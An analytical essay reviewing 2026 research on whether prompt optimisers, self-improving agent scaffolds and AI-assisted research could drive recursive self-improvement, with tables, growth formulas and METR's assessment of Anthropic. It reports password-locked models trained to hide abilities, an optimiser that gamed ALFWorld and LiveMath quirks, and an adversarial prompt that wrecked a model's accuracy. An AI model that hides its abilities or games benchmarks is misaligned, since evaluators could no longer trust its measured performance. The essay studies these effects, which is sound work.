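Research groups usually test a prompt method on benchmarks where it does well. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) compared their system, RSEA, under equal conditions with six others, including ReAct, a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. Every method used the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model for household tasks in ALFWorld and the same 30-billion-weight one for the other benchmarks.

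RSEA rewrites a general strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures after each batch of attempts. It adopts a rewrite as its final version only if the rewrite scores higher than every earlier version on separate validation tasks. If nothing beats the plain agent, RSEA returns an empty prompt. The table shows results without retries on the three benchmarks where all these methods have scores.

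| Method | ALFWorld, % solved | WebShop (online shopping), score from 0 to 1 | τ-bench (customer service), % solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 70.7 | 0.136 | 36.7 |
| RSEA | 69.3 | 0.437 | 40.0 |
| ACE | 66.9 | 0.453 | 40.0 |
| Stored workflows (AWM) | 65.4 | 0.460 | 51.7 |
| ReAct | 64.6 | 0.429 | 41.7 |
| GEPA | 63.9 | 0.415 | 41.7 |

Only two of these methods have scores on the fourth benchmark, GAIA. ReAct scored 16.7% and RSEA scored 13.3%, a difference of one question out of 30.

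The Dynamic Cheatsheet did best on ALFWorld and by far the worst on WebShop, where its notes badly distracted the agent. AWM's lead on τ-bench was six tasks out of 60. None of the methods came close to producing a sudden jump in capability. GEPA, the most efficient learner in the earlier comparison, did slightly worse than the plain agent on two of the three benchmarks.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute RSEA's reliability to its strict test for accepting changes. On WebShop, every prompt RSEA wrote lowered the validation score, so it kept none. The evidence from ALFWorld is weaker. Without the separate validation tasks, RSEA got a perfect score on the tasks it had learned from and 66.7% on new ones. The strict version got 67.3% on new ones, so the test hardly improved the agent, though it gave a much more accurate estimate of its performance.

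RSEA's gains were concentrated in a few kinds of task. For instance, the agent often had to examine an object under a lamp, and it usually failed to switch the lamp on first. One rule about the lamp helped raise success on these tasks from 6.7% to 26.7%. Success on cleaning tasks fell from 80.0% to 73.5%.

### Revealing, supplying and combining

People who think a model's weights limit what it can do would say that all these prompts only bring out abilities the model gained in training. That is a fair description of "Let's think step by step", which contains no information about arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced prompting with worked examples of reasoning, concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A prompt is also most likely to cause a sudden gain by revealing an existing ability,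 because the model doesn't have to learn anything first.

Other prompts supply knowledge that the weights lack. An AppWorld playbook can record how a particular app behaves, which the agent found out by trying it. The ceiling doesn't apply to such facts, but collecting them takes time. The amount that fits in a prompt is also limited. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are at most Vᴸ different prompts of length L, so a fixed model can show at most that many different behaviours in response. The most information a prompt can carry is:

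L × log₂V bits

Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 16.6 bits. The 18,282-token cheatsheet could therefore hold at most about 38 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 8 billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A prompt can hold a good manual, but far less knowledge than the weights.

This limit applies to information, not computation. Schuurmans proved that a fixed model with suitable prompts and an external memory can in theory carry out any computation, but the proof does not establish how much such a model can do in practice.

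A prompt can also combine skills that a model has but doesn't normally use together. The ALFWorld agent could switch on a lamp and could examine an object, and the new rule put the two in order. GEPA's search prompt similarly combined reading and searching. Such combinations could look like new abilities. But the starting success rates in these experiments were 6.7% and 38%, so the prompts made occasional successes more frequent, as the ceiling view predicts.

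A model may have an ability even when a long search finds no prompt that brings it out. Password-locked models show how this can happen. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how researchers train a model to hide an ability. The model learns to imitate a strong model when a password appears at both ends of the question, and a weak model when the password is missing or wrong. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

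The locked model has the ability in its weights, but its failures look like those of a weak model and contain no clue to the password. An optimiser that learns from failures would therefore have little information to use, and a blind search through ten-token strings could take up to 10⁵⁰ tries.

Nobody deliberately trains ordinary models this way, and the one famous natural case was much easier to find. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* lists several rivals to the step-by-step sentence, and "Let's think" alone scored 57.5% on MultiArith, so a search could have started there and improved from there. A large ability that responds only to one exact wording remains possible and would be the best case for a sudden jump, but researchers built all the examples known so far.

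### Do the gains shrink as models get stronger?

For general advice on how to reason, they clearly do. *Compile as Hypothesis* (November 2026) tested four families of prompt optimiser on strong reasoning models and found no gains on five outside benchmarks. Without safeguards, performance collapsed in three of five runs. The paper recommends diagnosing what limits a model before starting a search. For example, rewording the instructions won't supply knowledge the model lacks.

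Results on chess were less uniform. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested six optimisers on eight models using chess puzzles. Some combinations improved and others did not. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started below two rival models, Luna and Muse, and overtook both. With 48 combinations and the usual threshold for significance, two or three would seem to improve by chance alone. The optimised prompts also made seven of the eight models more expensive to run, so some of the improvement may have come from longer reasoning.

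The benefit of prompts that supply detailed knowledge shows little sign of shrinking. Zhang and colleagues ran ACE with four models on the financial labelling task and gave it the correct answers to learn from.

| Model | Score without a playbook, % | Gain, points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5 | 2.4 | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.6 | 7.2 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 7.6 | 26% |
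| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 7.5 | 28% |

The weakest model gained least, and among the others, stronger models removed a larger share of their errors. Each model wrote its own playbook, so stronger models may write better lessons, follow them better, or both. Four models on one task are not much evidence, and GPT-5.1 is now a year old. But the result fits the Pokémon runs, where the strongest model also benefited most from a scaffold it could edit.

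Strong models also remain sensitive to bad prompts. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and had it look for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. The prompt it found added trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to a normal instruction. Accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of giving its answer. This is weak evidence of how much a good prompt could help, since breaking a model's output is far easier than improving it.

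A better test would give several generations of one model family the same budget each for writing their own prompts. Half the tasks would depend on invented rules that no model could have seen in training, and half on reasoning alone. For comparison, each model would also get a careful human-written prompt, and a separate run would use the same budget for repeated attempts. If the gains on reasoning tasks disappeared in newer models but the gains on invented rules persisted, that would mean prompts mainly supply information. Large gains on the reasoning tasks in the newest models would mean that training still leaves a lot of ability unused.

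Researchers could also test each winning prompt on all the other tasks. Kojima and colleagues' sentence helped with arithmetic, coin flips, dates and shuffled objects, although nobody had tuned it for any of them. GEPA, ACE and RSEA produced a separate prompt or playbook for each benchmark. A single prompt that sharply improved a current model on many unrelated tasks would be much stronger evidence for a jump in capability than a prompt that produced a large gain on only one task.

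## Do the gains carry over to new tasks and new models?

A jump in general ability would require improvements found on some tasks to help with others, and evidence from single systems is mixed. Hyperagents' meta agent remained useful in a new field, while one version of RSEA solved every task it had learned from but only two thirds of new ones. In the second half of 2026, several groups tested this directly by having an AI system improve the scaffold around a fixed model. They then measured how well the new scaffold worked on tasks or models not used in the search.

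### Three sources of a higher score

A new scaffold can score higher because it is better, because it uses more computation, or because it exploits some quirk of the test. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separate these causes with four scores:

- **Start:** the original scaffold.
- **Scaled:** the original scaffold with as much computation as the new one uses, for instance by running it ten times and taking a majority vote.
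- **New:** the scaffold that the search produced.
- **Neutral:** the new scaffold after the removal of any parts that exploit quirks of the test.

The total gain, ΔS, is the new score minus the starting score. It divides into overfitting (O), extra computation at test time (T) and a remainder (G):

O = new − neutral

T = scaled − start

G = neutral − scaled

ΔS = O + T + G

Suppose the four scores are 40, 46, 80 and 58. The scaffold gained 40 points, of which 22 come from overfitting (O), 6 come from extra computation and 12 remain (G). An AI agent searches the scaffold for parts that exploit quirks of the test, and a person reviews what it finds. They can miss some of these parts, so O is a minimum and G is a maximum.

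Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, and 21 of them had statistically significant gains. On average, 54% of the gain was overfitting and 14% was extra computation. The averages for each benchmark, calculated from the individual results, are very different:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting (O) | Extra computation (T) | Remainder (G) |
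|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (listing many varied associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The most extreme case came from ALFWorld, where a search method called Meta-Harness had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the scaffold around a tiny model with 0.8 billion weights. The scaffold grew from 66 lines of code to 503, and its success rate on the search tasks rose from 0% to 100%. By then the scaffold never called the model. It had become an ordinary program with a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and fixed recipes such as "to cool something, use the fridge".

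The program also won 93.3% of held-out games, so it would have looked very successful in a normal test on new tasks. None of the games used in the search involved cooling anything. Claude Opus 4.8 probably knew the benchmark from its own training and wrote that knowledge into the code.

"Overfitting" is a slightly odd name for this, because the program does complete the household tasks, just as GPT-4o's saved program did solve the Game of 24. But the household program depends on the simulator's fixed rules and phrasing, and it adds nothing to what the small model can do elsewhere.

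The shortcut on LiveMath requires no mathematical ability. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This option was right all 21 times, and all three search methods learned to pick it. The held-out questions had the same flaw. With its new scaffold, the 0.8-billion-weight model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that included this option, but only 22 of the other 71.

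### What remained on software tasks

Some of the changes on SWE-bench Verified were fixes that should help any programming agent. For example, one scaffold began to warn the model when a command had failed to change any file, so that the model would not submit work it had not done. The scaffold also warned the model if its solution added 12 or more lines, because successful solutions to the search tasks had usually been short. Ding and colleagues classed this second rule as overfitting, and removing it eliminated 23% of the gain.

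A large remainder still doesn't guarantee that a gain will carry over to new tasks. In two of the five software settings, Ding and colleagues attributed the entire gain (four and six extra tasks out of 48) to G, yet both scaffolds did worse than the original on held-out tasks. As with prompts, part of a winning scaffold's score is usually luck. This method doesn't measure luck separately, so G probably includes it.

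The usual remedy is to choose the final scaffold by its score on separate validation tasks. This improved results on held-out tasks in 10 of 16 settings and made them worse in the other six.

In July, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had found even less transfer in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, with 45 tasks for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. With the improved scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the test tasks rose by 1.2 points, GPT-5.4's did not change and GPT-5.4 mini's fell by 1.4. Each test task counts for almost three points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, but it rules out a large gain on these tasks.

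Wang and colleagues also compared improving the scaffold with trying the task again. Given five attempts per task and access to the tests that decide success, the evolving scaffolds solved 79.0% of tasks at least once. Five independent attempts with the original scaffold solved 82.0%, and letting the system learn from each attempt before the next solved 87.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a basic scaffold is enough for most tasks in this benchmark, so a better one can add little.

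Unfamiliar games gave the opposite result. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goal of each game by playing it, and its score depends partly on how efficiently it plays compared with people. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 over 25 games with a strong fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it played. When it could rewrite only its memory, it averaged 59.3. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2.

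Each of these scaffolds was used for only one game, so the result isn't evidence that scaffolds transfer to new tasks. But it may matter more for a sudden jump in capability than evidence of transfer would. An agent that can quickly build the right tools for each new task has little need to reuse old ones, at least when the task gives frequent, reliable feedback, as these games do.

### Searches designed to generalise

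Other groups have tried to make the improvements general from the start. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) restricts both the edits its search may propose and those it may keep. Early rounds can combine several edits, while later rounds allow fewer, which makes it easier to see which edit helped. Before the system tests an edit, a critic checks it and rejects it if it mentions a particular task or answer. The system also measures how much the original scaffold's score varies by chance, and rejects any candidate that scores below the best so far by more than that amount.

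Extra computation has to pay for itself. If ΔC is the relative increase in token use, a candidate with a clear gain must satisfy:

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

For example, if β₀ is 0.10 and β₁ is 0.05 per point, a scaffold that gains four points may use at most 30% more tokens. Parts that haven't produced a gain for several rounds become candidates for deletion.

The largest improvement was 14.1 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the Terminal-Bench tasks used in the search. The same scaffold added only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. A search on legal work, with Claude Opus 4.8, had the reverse pattern:

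| Scaffold | Legal tasks used in the search | Average of three other office-work benchmarks | Million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Search without restrictions | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The restrictions lowered the gain on the legal tasks from 3.4 points to 1.1 but raised the gain elsewhere from 0.6 to 3.9. The largest gain on any one of the other benchmarks was 4.7 points, on JobBench. This is good evidence that restricting the search helps improvements carry over to other tasks. But the RRSI scaffold used 55% more tokens than the original, and some of the 3.9 points might disappear if the original had the same token budget.

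HarnessCompass, the system in *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also bars edits that refer to particular tasks. It asks the agent where the scaffold got in its way on each failed task, once before the agent learns the result and once after, and keeps only complaints that the record of the attempt supports. It improves the scaffold's executable parts and written guidance separately before merging them, because simultaneous edits can interfere with each other. GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 54% to 66% in five rounds, and Zhang and colleagues report that the scaffold also helped on held-out tasks and with other models.

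The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines usually base an edit on a single failed attempt. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Suppose two failed tasks each depend on ten parts of the scaffold, but have only three of those parts in common. If a single defect caused both failures, the agent has three parts to check instead of ten. It is also less likely to "fix" something specific to one task.

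With this method, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters improved from 50.8% to 93.3% on the Polyglot programming exercises. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% with the same scaffold, but it is probably the stronger model to begin with. Measuring how much the scaffold helped it would require comparing that result with its score without the scaffold.

### Gains that come with losses

An agent's average score can rise while it loses abilities it had before. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, looked for such losses in sixteen agents, produced by four search methods with two starting scaffolds on two benchmarks. Each agent tried every task eight times. All sixteen solved some tasks that their starting scaffold never had, but failed every attempt at others that it had solved at least once. One agent's success rate rose by 5.2 points even though it lost ten tasks while gaining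 13.

Some of this turnover is chance, since an unchanged agent would also solve a slightly different set of tasks if it repeated the eight attempts. Success rates on held-out tasks from the original benchmark rose for ten of the sixteen agents. The results on other benchmarks are harder to attribute to chance. Wang and colleagues moved the banking-service agents to a wider set of customer-service tasks, and the terminal agents to a benchmark of longer programming jobs called DeepSWE. Across all sixteen agents, scores rose by an average of 2.0 points on the original benchmarks and fell by an average of 0.1 points on the new ones.

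The arithmetic of losses is particularly unfavourable for strong agents. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, write the change in the success rate as:

change = (1 − p)r − pq

The same scaffold can help a weak model and harm a strong one, because the strong model has fewer failures to fix and more successes to spoil. If a scaffold fixes half of all failures and spoils a tenth of all successes, an agent that starts with a 50% success rate gains 20 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 4.

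TransHarness is designed to keep q low. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and writes a rule with two parts, a trigger that detects a kind of situation and advice about what to check there. It then replays records from other tasks and discards rules that would trigger almost everywhere or mostly in attempts that were going well. The full system scored 76.4% on DeepSWE, up from 73.2%. When the rules prescribed a particular fix instead of what to check, the score fell to 65.5%.

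Rules drawn from 25 or 50 programming tasks made the agent worse on DeepSWE, while rules drawn from 75 or 100 made it better.

The 3.2-point improvement has a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 8.8, so on its own it could be due to chance. But TransHarness did better than the original scaffold in all twelve combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, which is stronger evidence than any single result.

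The experiment also tested three rival methods with the same model and source tasks. Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the source tasks and lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. RRSI and another method, Self-Harness, each gained 0.3. None of RRSI's candidates had passed RRSI's own acceptance rule, so the method as designed would have left the agent unchanged. A competitor ran these comparisons and may not have tuned the rival methods as well as their inventors would have. Still, they suggest that RRSI's success on office work may not extend to every setting.

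### Moving a scaffold to another model

New models arrive every few months, and an improvement that works with only one of them has to be redone each time. Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, tested whether gains transfer when an agent improves itself without outside tasks or scores. The agent reads records of earlier attempts to modify itself, looks for points where its tools or procedures hindered it, and edits its own code. Each new version repeats the process, for ten generations. Because the agent sees no benchmark tasks during the search, it can't learn their quirks.

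The edits were plain ones, such as tools for viewing a range of lines, replacing an exact piece of text, and limiting how much output a text search returns. Each search ended with two agents. This table shows their results with a model that took no part in the search, alongside two similar tests by other groups:

| Search method and model | Model that then used the scaffold | Original scaffold | Transferred scaffold |
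|---|---|---|---|
| SelfSearch, GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7% | 83.3% and 85.0% |
| SelfSearch, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 79.2% and 76.7% |
| RRSI, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 11.2% | 14.6% |
| One part at a time, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | 10.0% | 37.5% |

The four SelfSearch gains are only two to five tasks out of 120, but all are in the same direction. Both the search and the tests involved only work on code, so they provide little evidence of whether the gains transfer to other fields.

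The last row comes from a small experiment in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), which is mainly a survey of the field. The experiment shows why code can carry over better than written instructions. The original agent often stopped without having changed or tested anything. One version of the scaffold added a written rule against this, but on tasks from an unfamiliar software project, the share of attempts that ended unverified rose from 15% to 30%. Another version had code that prevented the agent from stopping until it had made a change and run a test successfully. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, no attempts ended unverified, and the success rate on 40 held-out tasks rose from 5.0% to 40.0%.

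These large gains were measured against a very poor original scaffold, which let the agent act only 12 times and filled its context window with whole files. Even Gemini 4 Argon, a more capable model, solved only four of the 40 tasks with it. The experiment therefore shows that repairs to a broken scaffold can carry over from one model to another. Making such repairs is easier than improving a scaffold that already works.

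Shah and Kathrotia conclude from the wider literature that memory stores, structural checks and separately built control loops transfer between models far better than prompt wording does. This is probably because models differ in how they follow instructions, whereas a program that saves a file or blocks an empty answer behaves the same with any model. HarnessBank, a system in their survey, keeps a library of past code changes labelled by the failure each one addressed. It accepts a change only if the new code ran and the overall result improved. Its changes carried over reliably between models that tend to fail in the same ways, though a search with the final model still gave the best results.

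The improvements that carry over best are mostly tools, checks and ways of storing information. With memory, the store and the rules for using it carry over, but a note about one law firm's files doesn't help at another firm. Advice about what evidence to look for carries over much better than advice that prescribes an answer or depends on how one model behaves. More attempts help with many tasks, but the user pays for them every time. Shortcuts and lookup tables fail as soon as the quirk they depend on disappears.

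The improvements that carry over to new tasks and models have so far added a few percentage points to the scores of scaffolds that already worked. Most of the larger gains were in agents that had lacked something basic or in scaffolds used for a single game.

### A test for general improvement

A convincing test would close the gaps that these experiments left open:

1. Start with a mature scaffold, so that adding a missing basic tool cannot produce most of the gain.
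2. Improve it on tasks from one field, and have the same model propose the edits and do the tasks. A stronger model then can't write its own knowledge into the code, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for ALFWorld.
3. Freeze the scaffold, and only then write test tasks in five other fields, such as law, biology and logistics.
4. Give the original scaffold the same amount of computation per task, and count the tasks that the new one loses as well as those it gains.
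5. Repeat the test with a weaker and a stronger model, and compare each with its own starting score.

The test would have to be large. TransHarness ran 113 tasks three times with each scaffold and had a margin of error of 5.6 points. Reducing that to 1.5 points would take about 14 times as many tasks, or roughly 1,600 in each field.

A gain that appeared in all five fields at equal cost would be a general improvement. If it appeared only in fields where the agent mostly writes code, the search would have produced a better programming tool. If the frozen scaffold added nothing in a new field but its builder could quickly make a good one there, the general improvement would be in the builder's skill at improving scaffolds, as with the hyperagents.

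## Does each round of improvement make the next one easier?

Small improvements can still add up to a jump if each one makes the next one larger. Suppose the first round of improvement adds g units of ability, and every later round adds ρ (rho) times as much as the round before it. After n rounds, the total gain is:

g × (1 − ρⁿ) ÷ (1 − ρ)

This is Yudkowsky's chain reaction again, with rounds of improvement in place of neutrons and ρ in place of k, so the total levels off at g ÷ (1 − ρ) only if ρ is below 1. (At exactly 1 the formula breaks down, but every round simply adds g.) With a first gain of 20 units, it works out like this:

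| ρ | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 10 | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.04 | just under 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 7.7 | 130 | 200 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 200 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 22 | 47 | 319 | no limit |

It is hard to tell from the early rounds whether later gains will shrink or grow. If the first gain is 20 and each later gain is 10% smaller or 10% larger than the one before, the second gain will be 18 or 22. Those would be hard to tell apart in most experiments on AI agents, yet after 50 rounds the total gains would be 199 and about 23,300, respectively.

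In a real system, ρ would change along the way. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks a similar number into three parts:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI ability raises the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow as they pass through the loop if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

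In one of Burtsev's simulated runs, R starts at 0.75, rises to about 1.06 as more of each gain gets through, and falls back to 0.75 by the time AI is halfway to the limit of the current approach. That run reaches its stand-in for human-level AI in 12.9 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. In another run, R never exceeds 1, but feedback still saves 2.7 years. Burtsev chose the settings for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts, but the first run shows that R can exceed 1 for a while without causing runaway improvement.

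Burtsev also shows that a group can have an R above 1 even when none of its members does. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, the pair has an R of 1.1. Prompts and scaffold code are easy to copy, so this effect may well matter for them.

### Doublings of software and doublings of effort

ρ is hard to measure because ability has no natural unit. Economists and the research group Forethought use a related number with better units, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles once. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and scaffolds.

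Imagine that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort. But ideas get harder to find, and each new doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The two effects combine as follows:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

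If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research, so full automation is not enough for an explosion.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's best estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It also cites Epoch AI's estimates of 0.8 to 3.5 for several areas of software. Forethought puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%.

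Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a simpler method and estimate r at about 1. The computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, while research staff and chips have each roughly tripled, so each doubling of effort has come with about one doubling of efficiency. The result depends heavily on the estimate of yearly efficiency gains. The other estimates they list range from 1.5 times, for small models, to ten times, for all software improvements together, which would give an r from 0.4 to 2.1 by the same method.

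These differences have enormous consequences. If the first doubling took a year, the tenth would take:

| r | Time for the tenth doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 11,600 years |
| 0.8 | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 4.2 months |
| 3.6 | 4 days |

The published estimates range from progress that stalls to progress that accelerates explosively. Today's training runs are too slow for the pace in the last row, because each takes about three months by Forethought's estimate. No value above 1 can hold forever, because it would mean infinitely many doublings in a finite time. At 1.2, that time is a little over nine years. Forethought guesses that software could improve by about 12 factors of ten, or 40 doublings, before reaching physical limits.

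### The limit on experiments

The model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, but they also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's final training runs used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024, and experiments used the rest.

By another estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a company divides its budget efficiently, a 1% increase in an input that takes a third of the spending raises output by a third of a percent. Doubling the thinking while the chips stay fixed would then raise research effort by only 26%, and three such increases would double it. So if r is 1 for all inputs together, it is about a third for thinking alone, and each doubling of efficiency takes four times as long as the one before.

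Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 already counts only thinking, so the gap between the two figures is large. Much depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A better researcher may choose experiments more carefully and learn more from each. But if a project needs six days of thinking and coding and four days of running experiments, making the first part infinitely fast would make the whole project only 2.5 times faster. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far thinking and experiments can replace each other, using past changes in the relative prices of the two. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the results were inconclusive.

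A fixed supply of chips could also make new training methods less useful. There is evidence that past improvements in these methods mostly helped very large models. If so, a laboratory whose computing power stopped growing might find excellent new methods that its models were too small to benefit from. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably counter that researchers may have found methods that favor large models only because computing power was growing so fast.

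Some researchers ask how much each gain in AI ability speeds up research, instead of assuming that efficient software doubles research effort. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if one extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Even if that were true and the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point would have raised productivity by only 9%. A 15% gain per point would have required productivity to rise roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be strengthening.

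Spending data could provide a separate check. An older estimate implies that one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the model. If so, running AI researchers would have to account for at least half of all research spending for the loop to pass the threshold. No data on this share are public. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but that share could still be small if it started near zero.

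### Quick rounds in a small space

In this picture, the main advantage of the three routes is that their rounds are short. With ρ at 1.1, the gain per round doubles about every seven rounds. Seven rounds would take about eight days at the pace of Weco's accepted rewrites, and nearly two years if each round required a new model and one arrived every three months. So if scaffold improvement ever became self-sustaining, it could become visible very quickly.

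However, each route changes only part of the system. Suppose an agent spends $10 on each finished job, of which $5 is waste from a poor scaffold and $5 comes from the model's own slowness and mistakes. A perfect scaffold would double the agent's efficiency, and rewriting it further would not help. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt". Progress accelerates while AI improves one part of the system, then stalls when another part becomes the bottleneck. They expect the strongest boosts where results are easy to check, and give the example of elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can already do, which is much of what a scaffold does.

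Forethought similarly expects developers to use the quickest sources of improvement first and turn to slower ones as these run out. A new model would allow further scaffold improvements, so progress might come in spurts, each ending when the search for better scaffolds had exhausted the gains possible with the current weights.

The round-by-round results published so far mostly show shrinking gains. In both GEPA's privacy example and the law firm experiment, gains fell by more than half from the first round to the second. When a small network retrained on its own best Blocksworld plans, gains shrank by about 28% a round on average, even though its weights could change. These runs correspond to a ρ of about 0.7 or less.

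That probably understates ρ, because gains on these measures must eventually shrink however good the improver becomes. A privacy score can't exceed 100, and no plan can be shorter than the shortest possible one. Even so, a large first gain has not usually been followed by larger and larger ones.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a September survey that has the same main title as Chen's, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. But they say existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". They list poor feedback and changes that interfere with each other among the main obstacles.

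### The wider loop inside AI companies

AI companies also use their models to develop new models. This loop changes the weights, so it falls outside the three routes, but it gets most of the money and provides the best data.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a regular test that gives a cleaner comparison, Claude has to make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

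Claude is weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude that knew how the session had ended then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, and the increase between models is more informative.

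Outsiders disagree about what such figures mean for research as a whole. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a fourfold speedup very unlikely, if that means AI helps as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that eight times as much code of equal quality implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging their own speedup.

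METR later got a much closer look. It spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with data on unreleased models and about 15 staff interviews. In November, METR published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The main findings, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, are that:

- Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on its version of the capabilities index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
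- Faster growth in training computation did not cause this.
- AI's help with research probably accounts for most of it, chiefly through assistance to people and not through work that AI does alone.
- METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times.

METR's best estimate is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder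 Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

METR's result is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but weaker evidence that each gain makes the next one larger, because a company that doubled its pace once and then kept to it would also have made two years of progress in one. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump when Mythos arrived could explain the public models alone, but that the unreleased models make this explanation much harder to believe. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that develops its successors without human help less than a year away. But distinguishing continued acceleration from a new steady pace will take several more data points.

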